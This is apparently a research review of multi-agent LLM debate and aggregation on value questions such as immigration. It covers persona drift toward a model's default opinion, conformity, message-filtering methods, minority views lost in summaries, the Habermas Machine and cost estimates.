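The advantage of voting doesn't carry over to questions of value. Suppose 21 agents come from a population split 60–40 over whether to admit fewer immigrants. A majority vote would return the larger side's view about 83% of the time and would never show the split. Choosing the majority answer helps on a factual question because the right answer is more likely to win, but on immigration it leaves out the minority's view. An operator who wants the range of views, or their proportions, should collect independent answers and report all of them instead of choosing a winner.

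The argument about unchanged expectations still applies, because the proof doesn't depend on one answer being correct. "Fewer immigrants" can take the place of the right answer. If agents only counted one another's answers, discussion would leave the expected share of each position unchanged. But any single discussion could drift to 80% or 40%, so its final answers would estimate the population's 60% less reliably than the same number of separate answers. Real models may also lean toward one side or agree too readily, which would change the expected shares too.

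Writing independent first drafts would probably help here too. If agents answer before reading anyone else's response, they can't copy one another, at least in their opening statements. But Kaesberg and colleagues measured variety by how similar the texts were, so we don't know whether their method would preserve different opinions.

Any test of debate on open questions should also give debate and independent answers an equal budget. For example, it could compare a discussion among six personas with separate statements from the same six, with the same total amount of writing and the same model summarising both. The closest existing results are about facts. When Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies, 64.6% of the checkable claims in nine independent versions were supported, compared with 55.6% after debate. Choi and colleagues tested summaries of 30 news articles and found little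 change over the rounds of debate.

None of these experiments measures whether a discussion helps a reader understand a disagreement. A tenant's reply to the farmer's point about labour shortages may be valuable even if neither changes position, and separate statements wouldn't include that reply. Ferreira and colleagues accept that diversity might benefit tasks differently if they reward new ideas or synthesis. The logic puzzles are a poor guide to discussions of political disagreements, because a contradiction in a puzzle shows that an answer is wrong. An agent can reject an argument about immigration without contradicting itself, so if it changes its position, it may only be following the majority.

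## Do debating models converge, and toward whose position?

An agent that gives up its position on immigration may have followed the majority or drifted back to the opinion its underlying model would give without a persona. If agents follow the majority, groups with different members will converge on different positions. But if they drift toward the model's default opinion, every debate that runs on that model will tend to lose the same viewpoints.

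### Partisans move toward the default agent

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) staged debates between Republican and Democratic agents to see which way their views would shift. A language model wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, giving the two parties opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A "default" agent received only the instruction "You are an American", so that its answers would reflect the model's own leaning. Each debate had one agent of each kind, speaking in turn. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious a problem the topic was, from 0 to 10. Agents could not see one another's ratings or their own earlier ones.

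The partisan agents' ratings moved toward the default agent's, which hardly changed, when averaged over 40 debates per topic. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default agent leaned toward the Democratic agent, so the Republican agent moved a long way. On illegal immigration, the default agent leaned toward neither side, and both partisans moved toward the middle. The biggest shift came in the first round, and little changed after the third. These results are for GPT-3.5, and Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B produced similar results, but all three models are far weaker than current ones.

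The default agent could have persuaded the partisans, so Taubenfeld and colleagues also ran debates without it. The partisans still moved toward the default agent's position. Even two Republicans debating each other became more moderate. Groups of people often become more extreme instead. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing policy with people from their own side.

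These debates can't distinguish persuasion from persona drift, in which an agent gradually stops playing its part whatever the others say. Distinguishing them requires a control in which each agent writes alone. Jang and colleagues used such a control and found that letting agents read each other's writing hardly changed a group's final split of opinion. They had rerun Taubenfeld and colleagues' procedure with six GPT-6-sol agents, three on each side, for three rounds. In the debates where any agent changed sides, 47% of the agents had done so by the end. Two other models rated the arguments in these debates about as well justified as those in debates where no agent changed sides (1.94 and 1.98 on a scale from 0 to 3), so stronger arguments don't seem to explain the changes.

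Some agents never take up their assigned role. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents from six model families debated draft constitutions, and one agent had to play an adversary called the Hegemon. In two of the families, the Hegemon agreed with the other agents instead of opposing them. An operator who read only the list of personas would wrongly think the debate included an opponent.

### Retraining the model moves the agents

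Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's leaning without changing the personas. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, and trained an adapter for Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. This took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. When the original agents debated again on the retrained model, all three rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect.

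This is stronger evidence than the first debates provided, because only the model changed. The effect also grew with adapter size. The default agent's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to 5.1 with a rank-16 adapter and to 1.9 with a rank-256 one. The larger adapter also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 59.0% to 48.6%. Adding DPO training lowered the rating to 0.4 and reduced the MMLU score by only two points.

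According to Taubenfeld and colleagues, training can make agents hold a viewpoint more consistently than prompting does. That would favour community models over persona agents in a debate. But all the agents in each of their debates shared one retrained model, so the experiment shows that training can shift a whole group but doesn't test whether it can keep two sides apart. A direct test would have a model trained to hold Republican views debate one trained to hold Democratic views.

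*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) provides some related evidence from debates between models and users. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, and training the models on different political material could change this substantially.

### Other models, genders and groups

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three-way debate with five models: Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. The study ran ten debates per topic, each with ten rounds plus opening and closing statements. It also replaced the topic of racism with abortion and gave the agents more specific questions, such as whether a city should accept a factory that would create jobs but increase emissions. Mistral 7B, rather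 than the agents themselves, scored each statement from 1 to 7.

Republican agents again moved the most, usually toward the neutral and Democratic agents, which stayed near their starting points. Bandaru and colleagues had told the partisans to influence the neutral agent and the neutral agent to listen, which should have produced the reverse. One exception was the Llama 3.2 Republican on gun control, which moved toward stricter laws at first and then became more opposed to them. Another was DeepSeek-R1, which played its roles so weakly that all three agents' scores clustered together.

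When the Republican spoke first, all the agents' opening statements leaned further right, but this difference had disappeared by the closing remarks. A neutral agent running on the same underlying model as one of the partisans wasn't noticeably more likely to side with that partisan.

Adding a gender to the personas changed some positions, mostly when agents knew one another's gender. For example, female Republican agents were on average 0.32 points more conservative than male ones, but became more agreeable in debates with two male agents. Bandaru and colleagues compared many combinations of gender and topic with only ten debates each, so some differences will look significant by chance. They also misread one result, writing that male Republicans supported abortion more than female ones when the score measured agreement with a ban.

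The most useful finding for designing a debate is that adding a neutral agent can make partisan agents more extreme. Two agents from the same party rarely became more extreme when they debated alone, as in the earlier study. When a neutral agent joined them, two Republicans became more extreme on illegal immigration, and two Democrats did so on gun violence and abortion. In the Republican pairs without a neutral agent, one agent typically dropped its persona and argued against the other. Perhaps agents in a "debate" tend to disagree with someone, and a neutral participant lets the partisans do this without leaving their roles. Bandaru and colleagues tested the effect of group composition only with Llama 3.2.

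Agents can also converge without party labels. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on the small Llama-3.2-3B model held 362 debates with a neutral moderator and no instruction to agree. The average similarity of their final positions was 0.88 after three rounds and higher after seven. But this score measures how similar the texts are in meaning, so two statements that discuss the same considerations can score high even if they reach opposite conclusions.

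### Models without personas mostly keep their answers

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models debated 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The models gave their own answers instead of playing a role. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others combined three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the mixed committees combined Terra with two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

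Each member first chose an option and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then replied to one another for four or five turns. At each turn, a member received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test the other position, or no instruction about tone. Qian measured the effects in five ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How far a member says it agrees with the message it is answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
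| How much agreement another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, finds in the reply | Same label as the member's own in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Whether the member changes its option after a turn | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
| Probability of the option the member already holds | From 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling |
| Whether the member's last option differs from its first | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

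The tone instructions therefore changed what members said much more than what they chose. Mixing models also affected replies more than choices. Under hostile instructions, members of mixed pairs leaned toward disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% in pairs of Terra copies, but they switched options about as rarely as members of the Terra pairs.

Most changes came when a member conceded. Members that strongly agreed with a reply arguing against them almost always changed their option in the GPT-5.6 committees, and did so in 55% of such turns in the mixed committees. These rates come from only 16 to 20 turns per type of committee. In one case, a member switched after the other pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the first had missed.

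A stable answer doesn't prove that a member resisted persuasion, because both members may have chosen the same option at the start. Many pairs probably did, since even with no instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4% of the messages they answered. Qian therefore ran another test, privately instructing one member of a mixed pair to oppose the other's conclusion. The other member usually disagreed in return, but changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the debate continued normally. However, the prompt also contained both members' initial answers, so a member may have discounted the new argument because its opponent had originally agreed with it.

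Models also seem to keep their initial answers partly because those answers are in the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when the prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% when it also contained the initial answers. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these measurements, so the probabilities may not match how firmly the members held their answers in the debate.

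Arguments did somewhat affect how fully members endorsed their earlier reasons. Qian asked the two open-weight models to rate their previous statement from 1 to 7, once after the other member's argument and once after meaningless filler of about the same length. When both sides leaned toward disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's rating hardly changed.

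### Reconciling drift with stability

The partisan agents moved and Qian's committee members mostly didn't, but the two studies tracked different things. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave agents positions that often differed from the model's own, so the agents could drift back toward it. Qian's members started from their own answers. The scales also differ. An agent can lower its rating of a problem from 8 to 6 without changing sides, and Qwen3.8-27B's weaker endorsement would probably count as movement on a scale from 0 to 10. Qian's members could also see their own initial answers, while the partisans couldn't see their earlier ratings.

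The results suggest that agents tend to move toward the model's own opinion if they start elsewhere, and to stay there if they start with it. This is an inference, because neither study tested it on both kinds of agent. The retraining experiment supports it most directly, but only for Mistral 7B. The models in the two studies are also more than two years apart, and newer models may simply be better at keeping any position, including an assigned one. Jang and colleagues' results with GPT-6-sol show that recent persona agents can still change sides, though not necessarily toward the model's own opinion.

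One could test the inference by giving Qian's committees partisan personas and measuring how far each agent moves toward the answer its model gives without a persona. Leaving the agents' initial answers out of the prompt in half of the debates would show how much of the stability comes from seeing them. If the inference is right, an agent whose persona holds a viewpoint far from the model's own will represent that viewpoint best in its opening statement and less well as the debate continues.

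### How a minority view can vanish by chance

A debate can lose a viewpoint even if the model leans toward neither side. Suppose one of five agents wants fewer immigrants and the other four want to keep present levels. At each step, a random agent adopts the view of another random agent, until all five agree and one of the two views is gone.

The first step is as likely to add a supporter of fewer immigrants as to remove one. It adds one if it picks one of the other four agents (probability 4/5) and that agent copies the lone supporter (1/4), which gives a probability of 0.2. It removes one if it picks the supporter (1/5), who can only copy someone with the other view, so the probability is also 0.2. These probabilities stay equal however many supporters there are, so the expected share stays at 20%, as in Choi and colleagues' argument about beliefs in a debate.

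But the discussion can only end with everyone or no one wanting fewer immigrants. If p is the probability that everyone does, then

p × 100% + (1 − p) × 0% = 20%

so p is 0.2, and the minority view disappears with probability 0.8. On average, the agents need about eight steps to agree. Over 100 such discussions, about 20 would end in unanimous support for fewer immigrants, so the average would still match the starting group. A person who reads just one discussion would see one view. If the five agents started with five different views, four of them would always be lost.

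Real models differ from this because they have leanings. Suppose agents always adopt the view their model favours when they meet it, but adopt the other view only half the time. Each loss of a supporter of the disfavoured view is then twice as likely as a gain, and the probability that one supporter among five wins over the group is

1 / (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 1/31, or about 3%

If the model favours the minority view instead, the 2 in this series becomes ½, and the probability is about 52%. The strength of the leaning is invented, but the example shows how even a moderate leaning could decide most discussions.

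Real models also copy much less. Qian's members changed their option in about one turn in twenty, so a short debate that started with a disagreement would often end with one. Some debates look more like averaging than copying. In classical models of opinion dynamics, which Qian discusses, each agent moves to a weighted average of the others' opinions. The partisans who met in the middle on illegal immigration behaved somewhat like this. With averaging, a minority view still affects the result, but no agent holds it afterwards. In some versions of these models, agents average only opinions close to their own, so separate camps can survive.

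Models also change their answers without influence from others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had GPT-4o agents reconsider hard exam questions alone, after seeing other agents' answers, or after seeing those answers with reasoning. On the larger of two tests, agents changed 46.9% of their answers after seeing the others' answers. Of these changed answers, 55.1% also changed when the agent reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer. Of the answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, they switched 29.3% to another agent's answer when they could see it. Conformity was therefore substantial, but much less common than a simple count of changed answers would suggest.

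Seeing other agents' answers without their reasoning raised the rate at which agents changed their own answers by about 7 to 10 percentage points over reconsidering alone, and seeing the reasoning added only about 4 more. However, the questions had correct answers, and another agent's answer is better evidence about a fact than about whether a country should admit fewer immigrants.

### Changing what agents read

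Several systems try to reduce conformity during the debate. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) filters the messages before each round using diversity-aware retention (DAR). A separate call to a language model picks the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the system passes these on word for word so that the filter can't soften them. If two agents answer A and a third answers B, the first two read only the argument for B.

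The case for filtering is that similar responses add little information. Under simple assumptions, N responses with an average correlation of ρ are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four responses are worth 1.6 independent ones, and eight are worth only about 1.8.

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead control which agents read each other's responses. Their system, DEAR, compares the conclusions and reasoning of every pair of agents after each round. A small network then selects which responses each agent will read next, and another sets how random that agent's reply will be. The two networks learn from a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct, while the debating models need no further training.

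Both systems improved average accuracy over ordinary debate and over a vote without debate.

| Method and model | Tests | Ordinary debate | Vote | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAR, Qwen3-8B | Four maths tests | 65.3% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| DEAR, Qwen3-8B | Four question-answering tests | 65.5% | 68.2% | 73.7% |
| DAR, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Six mixed tests | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| DAR, Qwen2.5-3B | Same six tests | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
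| DAR, Falcon3-7B | Same six tests | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| DAR, Llama 3.1 8B | Same six tests | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

DEAR's gains also held for stronger models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 62.6% accuracy on three maths tests, compared with 49.3% for ordinary debate. With Qwen3-8B, DEAR used about a third as many tokens on the maths tests as ordinary debate, but more than twice as many as the vote.

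DAR's gains are smaller, and its preference for disagreement explains only part of them. The method also shows each agent how uncertain the other responses are and which answer won the last vote. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3% and DAR 79.7%, but a version of DAR that kept similar answers instead of conflicting ones scored 73.0%. The filter also removed fairly few messages, keeping an average of 2.7 to 3.8 of every four in the tests that counted them. Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of two debate rounds for each method, which gives every form of debate a slight advantage over the vote.

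Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, drop the goal of consensus altogether. They describe an agent's answer as a product of its own reasoning and its tendency to conform:

P(answer) ∝ P_alone(answer) × exp(c × S(answer))

Here P_alone is the probability that the agent would give the answer by itself, S measures how well the answer matches what the other agents said, and c is the strength of conformity. If an agent alone would give the majority's answer with probability 0.3, and S is 1 for that answer and 0 for the alternative, then a c of 2 raises the probability to 0.76 and a c of −0.5 lowers it to 0.21. Cui and colleagues assume that c is positive under a neutral prompt, and try to lower it by telling agents to look for errors in the others' reasoning and to change their answer only if their own is clearly wrong. They warn that this can make agents change their answers too rarely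 on easy questions.

Free-MAD scores every answer that appeared during the debate instead of taking a final vote. An answer gains points when agents adopt or keep it and loses points when they abandon it. Later changes count for less because agents are more likely to be conforming by then. Cui and colleagues report better accuracy than existing debate methods on eight reasoning tests, with only one round of discussion.

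None of the three evaluations measured whether a range of opinions survives debate. Of DAR's six tests, the one closest to measuring opinion asks the model to predict which of two assistant replies a human rater preferred. With Qwen2.5-3B, DAR scored 47.7% on this test and ordinary debate scored 46.0%. But each question has a single correct label, as in the etiquette experiment.

The methods would also need changes before they could protect minority views. DEAR's networks couldn't learn from correct answers on a question about immigration, so they would need another reward, such as coverage. Free-MAD's scoring would penalise a view that agents abandoned, even if they did so only because their personas had drifted. DAR's filter seems the easiest to reuse, since finding disagreement doesn't require knowing who is right. But its announcement of the majority's answer could encourage agents to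 conform, so an operator should probably remove it.

Qian proposes giving debating agents different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree. In an immigration debate, the farmer's agent might receive figures on unfilled harvest jobs, and the tenant's agent might receive local rent records. Each could then give the other information that the underlying model didn't already contain. Qian leaves a direct test to future work. Even if the agents still converged, an operator could keep their opening statements and report the original disagreement in the final answer.

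## Which views survive in the final answer?

Even if every viewpoint lasts through a discussion, the aggregator may leave some of them out of the answer. Suppose four contributors have commented on whether a country should admit fewer immigrants:

- Farmer: "No. Without seasonal workers, my crop rots in the field."
- Nurse: "No. My ward can't fill its shifts without staff from abroad."
- Tenant: "Yes. New arrivals compete for the same flats, and my rent has gone up by a third. Cut the numbers until there are enough homes."
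- Asylum seeker: "The number is the wrong thing to argue about. I've waited two years for a decision, and I can't work until I get one."

An aggregator might produce this answer: "Immigration is a complex issue. Farms and hospitals both rely on foreign workers. Some renters are concerned about housing costs." This omits the asylum seeker's point and weakens the tenant's demand for a cut to a concern about housing costs.

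### Checking an answer against its inputs

*Modular Pluralism* tests how much of the comments the aggregator keeps. It uses an entailment model to check whether each comment implies each sentence of the final answer. A comment counts as reflected if it implies at least one sentence, and a sentence counts as new if no comment implies it.

On average, the final answer reflected 51.2% of the comments, and 33.8% of its sentences were new. It reflected more of the comments from models trained on Reddit (57.7%) than from those trained on news (44.7%), perhaps because the Reddit models' comments were more unconventional. Feng and colleagues found no significant bias against left, centre or right. The stronger aggregators, LLaMA3-8B and ChatGPT, reflected more of the comments but also added more sentences of their own. An added sentence may supply a value that all six comments missed, or it may be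 filler.

The invented answer above shows how this test can go wrong. Neither the farmer's comment nor the nurse's implies the whole sentence about farms and hospitals, so a strict entailment model would count both comments as missing and the sentence as new. The tenant's comment implies that some renters are concerned about housing costs, so it would count as reflected, even though the answer dropped the demand for a cut. The test also ignores how much space a view gets and whether the next sentence dismisses it. If all the comments called the issue complex, an answer could "reflect" every comment by repeating that phrase. The true share of surviving views could therefore be higher or lower than 51.2%.

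*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a stricter check for debates. It extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker, then measures what the summary omits and what it credits to the wrong person. An operator could use this check on a pool of community models only if the answer attributed each view to a community, which the merged paragraphs in *Modular Pluralism* don't do.

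### Which opinions summaries miss

The same problem arises when models summarise real people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise Americans' written opinions on public questions. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes life, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each and asked participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. A classifier trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

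All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Most models also did worse on opinions with unusual content, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. One such opinion praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race. Randomly chosen groups differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. The two minority groups shared fewer than 10% of their opinions, so a system that protects people who feel outnumbered could still leave out unusual arguments.

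These gaps are small, and the classifier is imperfect. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. If it is less accurate on unusual opinions, its errors may explain part of the gaps. A summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave out most individual points, while an aggregator with six comments has less need to.

Shetty and colleagues suspected that aggregators favour comments in certain positions. The introduction to the 18-model study lists order bias among its findings, but the study's analysis reports no meaningful effect of order. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the introduction's claim.

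Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models tend to summarise common points well and rare but informative ones badly. A summary of a public consultation could therefore omit the views of the few people whom a policy would seriously harm. In the immigration example, the asylum seeker could be one of them.

### Five ways to finish

Besides writing a summary, the aggregator can select one voice, count votes, average the answers or report the disagreement. To illustrate averaging, suppose the aggregator gives "admit fewer immigrants" a probability of 0.1 after the farmer's comment, 0.2 after the nurse's, 0.9 after the tenant's and 0.4 after the asylum seeker's. The outputs below are invented, like the comments.

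| Way to finish | Result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Farms and hospitals rely on foreign workers, but some renters are concerned about housing costs." | The asylum seeker's point and the tenant's demand for a cut |
| Selection, for a user who asked for a renter's view | "Cut the numbers until there are enough homes." | The other three views |
| Vote | No cut, by two votes to one, with one abstention | Everyone's reasons |
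| Weighted mixture, with equal weights | 40% for a cut, 60% against | Everyone's reasons, and who holds which view |
| Report of disagreement | "The farmer and the nurse oppose a cut because of staff shortages. The tenant wants one until there are more homes. Neither side has answered the other. The asylum seeker thinks delays and the right to work matter more than numbers." | A single answer |

Selection preserves the tenant's view at full strength, as a user who asked for it would want. The mixture represents the asylum seeker's view worst, because 0.4 looks like mild uncertainty when the comment rejects the question. A vote would at least let the asylum seeker abstain.

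The report keeps the most views, but a model has to write it and can weaken or omit some of them. The report could also exaggerate the conflict. The farmer and the tenant might both accept more seasonal visas combined with more house building, but a list of their positions wouldn't show this, so the system would have to search for such compromises.

### A machine that looks for common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built such a system at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its contributors are people, usually in groups of five, who never talk to one another directly. Each person privately writes a short opinion, and the machine then produces a group statement in three steps:

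1. A language model with 70 billion weights, fine-tuned on earlier groups' opinions and well-rated statements, drafts 16 candidate statements.
2. A smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
3. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Under this rule, nearly identical drafts don't split the vote.

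The machine repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants themselves rank. They then write private criticisms of the top statement, the machine drafts revised versions, and the participants rank those too.

The Schulze method picks the draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. So three of five members who agree on the best draft can decide the result, even if the other two rank it last. Any protection for the minority has to come from the drafts and the criticisms. A different rule could protect minorities more directly, and an earlier version of the system tested one that considered only the most dissatisfied member.

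The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had some training and could earn a bonus for writing a popular statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings for fairness and for including the minority's view did not differ significantly between the two.

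In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. People may like a text more after putting work into it, so Tessler and colleagues also had participants compare revisions that used their criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Participants gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their criticisms.

Agreement within a group, measured as the gap between the share on one side and the share on the other, also rose by about eight percentage points, but not in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, gave similar results. In that assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

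### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much the minority influenced each statement. They used a text encoder to place every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree", then calculated which weighted average of the majority's and minority's positions best matched each statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms seem to have increased the minority's influence.

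For example, suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), and the minority's average 0.2. A minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2 = 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.58. But a statement that took no position would score 0.5, which gives a minority weight of 0.5. The measure can't distinguish a real compromise from a vague statement, and it doesn't show whether the minority's reasons appear in the text.

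Participants' own views moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved toward the majority. A minority can therefore have more than its share of influence on the text and still lose supporters.

### Criticisms of the search for consensus

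One objection is that deliberation shouldn't aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for agreement may conflict with people's autonomy in a discussion, and that Habermas himself didn't want discussions structured to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that a system's optimisation target, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

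Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can include a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by members of the same team, presents the machine as a way to navigate the trade-offs between participation, equality and careful discussion. The essay says a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". That would answer much of the objection, but the machine picks the draft it predicts people will rank highest, so it will state a disagreement clearly only if they like drafts that do so.

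A related objection, raised by Lazar and Manuali, is that people may endorse a statement because it is vague. They expect such statements to win less support when real interests are at stake. The outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than human ones, which is some evidence against vagueness, but they judged only the first statements, not the revised ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that optimising for approval in large groups might produce short, bland statements.

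The essay's remedy is to divide a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then merge the statements in two further stages. Participants could check the text at every stage, but a view could also be lost at each one. If a minority view survives each of the three stages with a probability of 0.8, it reaches the final statement about half the time.

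Lazar and Manuali also ask why a losing minority should accept a result that it can't inspect. With an ordinary vote, anyone can recount the ballots. A language model might write a different statement on a second run, and someone could try to manipulate it. They suggest showing people their predicted votes and letting them correct mistakes. This would make the election easier to check, but not the choice of drafts.

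The machine also doesn't check facts, and its private exchanges give people no chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

### A system that reports disagreement

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, September 2026) takes the opposite approach by treating a failure to converge as a result worth reporting. Persona agents, each with a demographic background and a value system, debate a policy in a simulation for officials.

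The system first lists the people whom the policy would affect. It then runs a debate and records it as an argument graph, a diagram of which arguments attack which others. Each agent must state its proposal as a claim with grounds. An agent that objects must quote the argument it is attacking, and the system treats an unanswered objection as conceded. The system then applies a formal theory to the graph to determine which proposals survive. Roughly, an argument survives if every attack on it is defeated. Finally, the system judges the proposals by one or more standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and writes a separate report for each standard.

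In the immigration example, the nurse might quote the tenant's proposal to cut immigration and object that wards would close. If the tenant didn't reply, the objection would stand. If the tenant proposed exempting hospital staff, the nurse would have to answer that. Readers could see where the argument stopped, which they couldn't do with a merged paragraph.

This rule is weak because a model may fail to answer for reasons unrelated to the argument. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts can make agents return empty replies, and KITA AI could treat an empty reply as a concession. An agent that drifts from its persona might also concede too easily. An operator should therefore check why an objection went unanswered before concluding that it was good.

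The short paper on KITA AI doesn't evaluate outcomes. It describes three uses of the system, including one that tries to reproduce the outcome of a past policy debate with web searches limited to earlier dates, but reports no accuracy figures or reactions from officials. So we don't know whether the graphs represent the arguments faithfully or whether the reports lead to better decisions. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output isn't a public consultation and needs expert interpretation, and that if the list of personas omits a voice, the later stages can't recover it.

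They describe the Habermas Machine as aligning with majority opinion, which is only partly fair. Its voting rule favours majorities, and opinions moved toward the majority, but its revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight. The evidence for it is also much stronger, since thousands of real participants judged its statements.

### Consensus or disagreement, by use

Consensus makes the most sense when a group needs one text to act on, such as a neighbourhood association's rules or a contract. The members can criticise the drafts and reject the result. The Habermas Machine experiments tested a similar situation, though with lower stakes.

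That evidence doesn't carry over to a pool of community models or a debate among persona agents, because neither includes real participants who can object. The minority gained extra weight only after people had criticised the first statement. Community models could write criticisms too, but their approval wouldn't show that the communities approved. Without real participants, it is safer to report disagreement than to claim an agreement that nobody made.

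A report also suits an official choosing a policy, who needs to know who would lose and why. The official can seek a compromise afterwards, or put the remaining disagreement to a vote among real people. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration out of curiosity probably needs a shorter version, with the main positions and the best reason for each.

A large group's views can be presented in more than one statement without giving the full record. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, a platform that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and shows where they disagree, and systems that choose a small set of statements to represent opinions proportionally. If four statements represent 100 people, a group of 25 who share a view is entitled to one, but a group of five with a rare objection isn't. A proportional set can therefore leave out the people a policy would harm most.

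A report of disagreement has the opposite problem, false balance. If the contributors are a representative sample, the operator can fix this by reporting how many people hold each position. With four invented personas, those counts would reflect only which personas the operator chose.

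## What do these systems cost, and do adapters and routing make them cheaper?

A model has to write comments for the farmer, the nurse, the tenant and the asylum seeker, and an aggregator has to read all four before it can report where they disagree. The cost depends on how often the models run, how much text they read and write, and how much memory they occupy. Adapters reduce memory use, and routing reduces the number of runs by querying models for only some of the communities, though this also narrows the range of views.

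### Calls and tokens

The estimates below are based on 300 tokens for every comment, debate message and final answer, and exclude the question and the instructions. In each debate, agents write opening statements alone and then revise them twice, each time after reading everyone's latest message. An aggregator summarises their final messages.

| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
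|---|---|---|---|
| One prompted model | 1 | 0 | 300 |
| Pool of six, comments summarised | 7 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Pool of six, one comment selected | 8 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Pool of six, distributions averaged | 12 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Debate among three agents | 10 | 6,300 | 3,000 |
| Debate among six agents | 19 | 23,400 | 5,700 |

As agents join a debate, the number of tokens they read grows fastest. Each of n agents reads n messages, including its own, so at 300 tokens per message, one round takes n² × 300 tokens of reading, or 2,700 for three agents and 10,800 for six. If six agents also reread the messages from earlier rounds, the second round alone takes 21,600. If each of the six read only two messages, a round would take 3,600. Limiting which messages agents read can therefore save many tokens, as it did for the DEAR system on maths tests.

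Waiting time depends more on how much a model writes than on how much it reads, because it can process its whole input at once but has to write one token after another. In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 44 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model with one adapter, so a 300-token answer takes about 7 seconds. With enough hardware, six community models can write at the same time, so a user of the pool waits about 14 seconds for one comment and then the summary. Either debate takes at least 27 seconds, because the opening statements, the two revisions and the summary have to follow one another.

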